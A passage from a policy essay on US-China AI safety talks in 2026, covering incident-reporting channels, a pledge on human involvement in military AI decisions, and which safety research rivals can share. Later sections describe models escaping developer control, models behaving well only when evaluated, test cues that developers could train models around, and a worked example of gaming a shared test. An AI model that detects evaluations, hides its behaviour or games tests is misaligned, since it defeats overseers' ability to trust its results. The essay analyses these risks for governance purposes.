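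That argument may help persuade sceptics in Washington, but it's a poor way to encourage openness in Beijing. It implies that a Chinese researcher who tells American colleagues about a weakness in a model is supplying intelligence. Visits between the two countries' nuclear weapons scientists had the same double purpose, but both sides still found them worthwhile.

On 20 September US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York for trade talks and also discussed AI, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). The Americans proposed a dialogue in which the two countries would notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security. Bessent said the world's two leading AI powers should move "from opaque to more transparency".

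Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the talks the first AI dialogue within the two countries' economic and trade consultations, and said follow-up would go through the same channel. According to National Business Daily, He Lifeng led the Chinese side and Scott Bessent led the American side. Scientists may have advised them, but neither government put a scientist or a defence official in charge.

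This means AI safety also has to compete with trade. ABC News reports that when Xi Jinping visited Washington later that week, the two presidents extended their trade truce by only two months. Nobody has formally tied the AI talks to tariffs, but if the trade consultations broke down, the AI talks would lose their meeting place and the two officials leading them would have other priorities.

The summit ended on 25 September, and *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reported that day that the presidents had finished without a formal AI agreement. Late that night the White House released a list of outcomes that included a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for communicating about incidents. The White House said that both sides had agreed to use its term for AI, "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence"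 dialogue amid AI tensions*). The announcement from Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, still used "artificial intelligence" (*Urgent*, 2026).

China's foreign ministry also announced that the two sides would sign a separate memorandum on preventing crises between their armed forces and communicating during them. The ministry gave few details. The two governments dealt with civilian and military risks at one summit but planned different mechanisms for each. Of the four degrees of sharing, this is closest to separate bodies at one negotiating table.

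### What counts as an incident

It was not clear in September which incidents would be serious enough for the new channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. 玉渊谭天, in *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, gives a Chinese view of how the November talks might settle this. The author is a social media account connected to China's state broadcaster, and it cites people involved in the Chinese negotiations. It lists three possible subjects:

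1. Common definitions and grades of risk, including which kinds of model behaviour amount to a serious loss of control.
2. Rules for reporting incidents such as a model's escape from its developers' control. These would cover what to report, how quickly, what information to share and what happens if a government fails to report.
3. A wider framework for AI governance in which China participates fully and more countries have a say.

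The definitions and reporting rules would draw heavily on alignment research. To decide whether a model has escaped control, officials need to know what it was supposed to do, what it did and whether it hid anything. A model that behaves well only when it is being evaluated is a difficult case. If a developer discovers this before release, it might treat the discovery as a failed test, while a foreign government might consider it a near miss and expect a warning.

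Suppose the governments agree to report every case in which a model evades its developer's controls, and one country's laboratories have 300 such cases a year, almost all in harmless experiments. Reporting every case would overwhelm the government channel, but reporting only those that cause damage would leave out the experiments from which researchers could learn most. It would be more useful to report urgent incidents through the channel and publish the experiments in the ordinary way.

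Each government's incentive to report an incident also depends on the kind of incident. A state gains from warning its rival if a model is attacking computers in both countries, because the rival can help stop it. It gains much less from admitting that its own military model failed in private. A reporting rule without verification would probably work best for incidents that the other side would notice anyway.

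### A promise about military decisions

Xi and President Trump met again on 19 November, in Shenzhen. According to Xinhua's report *Xi meets Trump* (Xiong, 2026), Xi called for closer coordination on AI's security risks and said that AI must always remain under human control. Trump named "super intelligence" as one area for stronger cooperation, along with farm products and energy.

The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had also agreed on limits for military AI. Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two versions of the promise. Bessent first said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". He later described it as a rule against launching a major military operation without human involvement.

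A drone's choice of a single truck to attack is a military decision but hardly a major operation, so the broad version would require a person to take part, while the narrow one might not.

Xinhua's report of the meeting does not mention any promise about military decisions. That doesn't prove Bessent wrong, because official reports leave things out, and Xi's remark about human control is compatible with Bessent's account. But the two governments have not published a shared text that would settle the scope:

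| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| **Purpose of the dialogue** | Exchange views on risks and benefits | Exchange views on risks and benefits, and jointly prevent misuse and abuse |
| **What to discuss next** | Good practice in testing advanced models before release | Grades of risk, incident reports and a wider framework |
| **Human control** | A human involved in military decisions, or at least in major operations | AI always under human control |

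Even the broad version would be difficult to verify. An officer who had to approve 200 targets an hour proposed by a model would have 18 seconds for each. An electronic log could prove that someone pressed a button each time, but not that anyone had considered whether the target was a tank or a school bus. To check that, inspectors would need to see what was on the officer's screen and the reasons for each decision, which would reveal how the army fights.

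In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) compares the September arrangements with the confidence-building measures of the Cold War, which could reduce the risk of accidental escalation. Lonergan argues that the arrangements are not arms control, because they don't restrain either country's AI development, change the balance of power, or include any means of verification or enforcement.

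Bessent's announcement, two weeks after Lonergan's article, added a promise about conduct but no way to check it. By Lonergan's standard, it is still better to judge the arrangement by whether it helps the two sides understand each other than by whether it limits their weapons.

The lack of verification has mixed effects on research. Without inspectors, no one collects secret inspection data that might end up in a scientist's paper, but the governments also have no immediate need for the tests and instruments that alignment researchers could help invent. If the governments later decided to verify the promise, inspections would bring much of the secrecy that civilian researchers fear.

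### Did the November exchange take place?

The September agreement included a promise of another exchange by November. On 8 October a journalist asked Mao Ning, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, when the exchange would happen and whether senior officials would attend. She referred the question to the department responsible.

On 10 November Bessent said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue. He also expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This was the closest either government came to promising to share safety research.

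The presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen, and the American side may count that as the promised exchange. But a caption on Gilad Abiri's opinion article in the Chinese news outlet Caixin, published on 24 November, still described the next dialogue as set for November. As of 5 December, neither government seems to have announced a separate session, named any attendees or reported any sharing of research.

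The two delegations may have met privately. If they did, the secrecy would have kept outside researchers from learning from the exchange or correcting it. The presidents were expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

Two other remarks suggest that any exchange might be narrow. In September Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. On 20 November Bessent called that lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using. An American official who believes this will want to hear about Chinese safety problems, but will hesitate to offer help that might also improve Chinese models.

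### Choosing what rivals can share

Bucknall and colleagues wrote *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* to deal with this problem. They argue that the danger depends on the subject, so governments need not accept or reject cooperation as a whole. For each area of research, they consider three kinds of risk:

- **Dangerous capabilities.** Joint work might make AI more powerful in general, or help a rival to catch up.
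- **Sensitive information.** Researchers might reveal commercial or military secrets while explaining a method or a result.
- **Opportunities for harm.** A partner might use the project to plant a flaw in shared software, get into a computer system or learn how to defeat a safeguard.

They weigh these against the benefits, such as lower risks for everyone and methods that both sides trust. Verification mechanisms and shared protocols look most promising, while shared infrastructure and evaluations look riskier.

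They were considering research cooperation between rivals, so the effect of bringing in military negotiators has to be worked out from the same questions:

| Area | Without military negotiators | With military negotiators |
|---|---|---|
| **Verification mechanisms** | One of the better areas | Better for agreeing what to check, worse for work on real military sites |
| **Protocols** | One of the better areas | Little change for written procedures, much worse for details of real incidents |
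| **Infrastructure** | Riskier | Worse in nearly every respect |
| **Evaluations** | Riskier | Published methods change little, but results and unpublished test questions become much more sensitive |

Verification mechanisms include tools that show how much computing power a training run used. These tools don't make a model more capable, and if states develop them jointly, each state is more likely to trust them because its own engineers helped with the design. The main risk is that an engineer who knows the design well may also know how to fool the tool.

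Military negotiators could contribute most by telling researchers at the start what governments want to limit. Researchers might otherwise spend two years building a tool to measure the size of training runs, only to learn that the governments wanted to limit how weapons choose targets. The Group of Scientific Experts had a similar advantage because its members knew they were designing a system to detect nuclear explosions.

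Testing the tool on real equipment is riskier than testing it on a laboratory model. In a civilian data centre, researchers may learn a company's secrets. At a site where an army keeps its own chips, they may learn how much computing power the army could use in a war. Researchers from both countries could therefore develop and publish the tool together, then leave its use at military sites to official inspectors.

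Protocols are written procedures, such as those for reporting an incident, recording a test or shutting down a model that misbehaves. They contain little that would improve a model, and many could be public from the start. Bessent's best practices for testing models before release would count as protocols as long as the two sides shared how they organise tests but not the tests themselves.

With military negotiators present, a blank incident form would still be harmless, but a completed one could reveal military weaknesses. A report that a model ignored a command at 3 a.m. could help a researcher find the cause, but if the model controlled a radar, an enemy might learn from the same report when the radar was unreliable. Negotiators would also have a reason to define "incident" to cover their rivals' likely failures and leave out their own. Researchers could avoid some of these problems by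 agreeing on the form for civilian models first and letting military negotiators copy it.

Shared research infrastructure, such as software for running experiments or a pool of computers, could save money and make results easier to compare. But a partner could hide a flaw in the software, and the computers could train a more powerful model as easily as test an existing one.

Export controls already make American-Chinese work on AI safety awkward. Bessent said that Nvidia's H200, which he called a second-tier chip, was still the most advanced one that China could buy with a licence. If a joint project gave Chinese researchers remote use of better chips, officials would see it as a way round the rule. Involving military negotiators would increase the suspicion, since each side would ask whether the project was helping the other's army. Open software that each country runs on its own computers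 would avoid the need to share chips. Each side could also inspect the code, though even a careful inspection can miss a well-hidden flaw.

### The test for behaviour under evaluation

Testing whether a model behaves differently under evaluation belongs in the riskier group, but some parts of the test are much safer than others.

The scoring method is the safest. Vishwarupe and colleagues have published the subtraction it relies on, and Li and colleagues have released software and transcripts for checking whether models recognise a test. Chinese and American researchers who repeated this work together would reveal almost nothing new and might find mistakes that either group would miss alone.

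Techniques for drawing out a model's hidden behaviour are riskier because they can also improve the model. That concern applies even if only civilians are involved.

The cues that reveal a test are also dangerous to share. If researchers know that a model detects unusually tidy file names, they can make the next test more realistic. But a developer who wants to cheat can use the same information to train the model to look for other signs. Scientists could share the general finding that file names matter but keep secret the names they plan to use next.

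Involving military negotiators would hardly affect the risk of sharing the scoring method, which is public, but it would change the consequences of sharing results. A finding that a company's model behaves worse outside tests embarrasses the company. If the model helps command ships, a rival would learn from the same finding that the model's behavior in peacetime exercises is a poor guide to how it will act in war.

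They would also give each government a motive to weaken the test. Suppose an agreement lets a military model break a rule in no more than 10% of test scenarios. Each country writes 50 of the 100 scenarios. One country trains its model to pass its own 50, but the model still breaks the rule in 20% of the others:

Average rate: (50 × 0% + 50 × 20%) / 100 = 10%

The model passes, although it would break the rule 20% of the time in situations its owner hadn't prepared for, which is twice the rate the agreement allows. Testers can expose the cheating by reporting the two halves of the test separately, since the model breaks the rule in 0% of the situations its owner prepared for.

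Separate reporting helps only if the country doesn't see its rival's scenarios in advance. Researchers could publicly agree on how to write and score a scenario, while each side kept its own scenarios secret until the test day. This would give up part of the openness that let Li and colleagues correct earlier work. Researchers could recover some of that openness by publishing every scenario after use, so that outsiders could look for mistakes before the next round.

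The same division could determine who attends which meeting. Scientists could develop the scoring method at a university or under the UN's civilian dialogue, where no one has authority to discuss weapons. Military negotiators could then meet elsewhere to bargain over which models to test with the published method and what score to allow. They would need a few technical advisers, some of whom would probably come from the same small field as the scientists.

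An adviser who attended both meetings would have to be careful in each. For example, a Chinese colleague might ask an American adviser how an American model had recognised a test. At a university, the adviser would naturally explain it and perhaps start a joint paper. But if the adviser had worked with a military delegation the week before, the Chinese government might see the question as a chance to learn about weapons, and the American government might ask why anyone had answered it.
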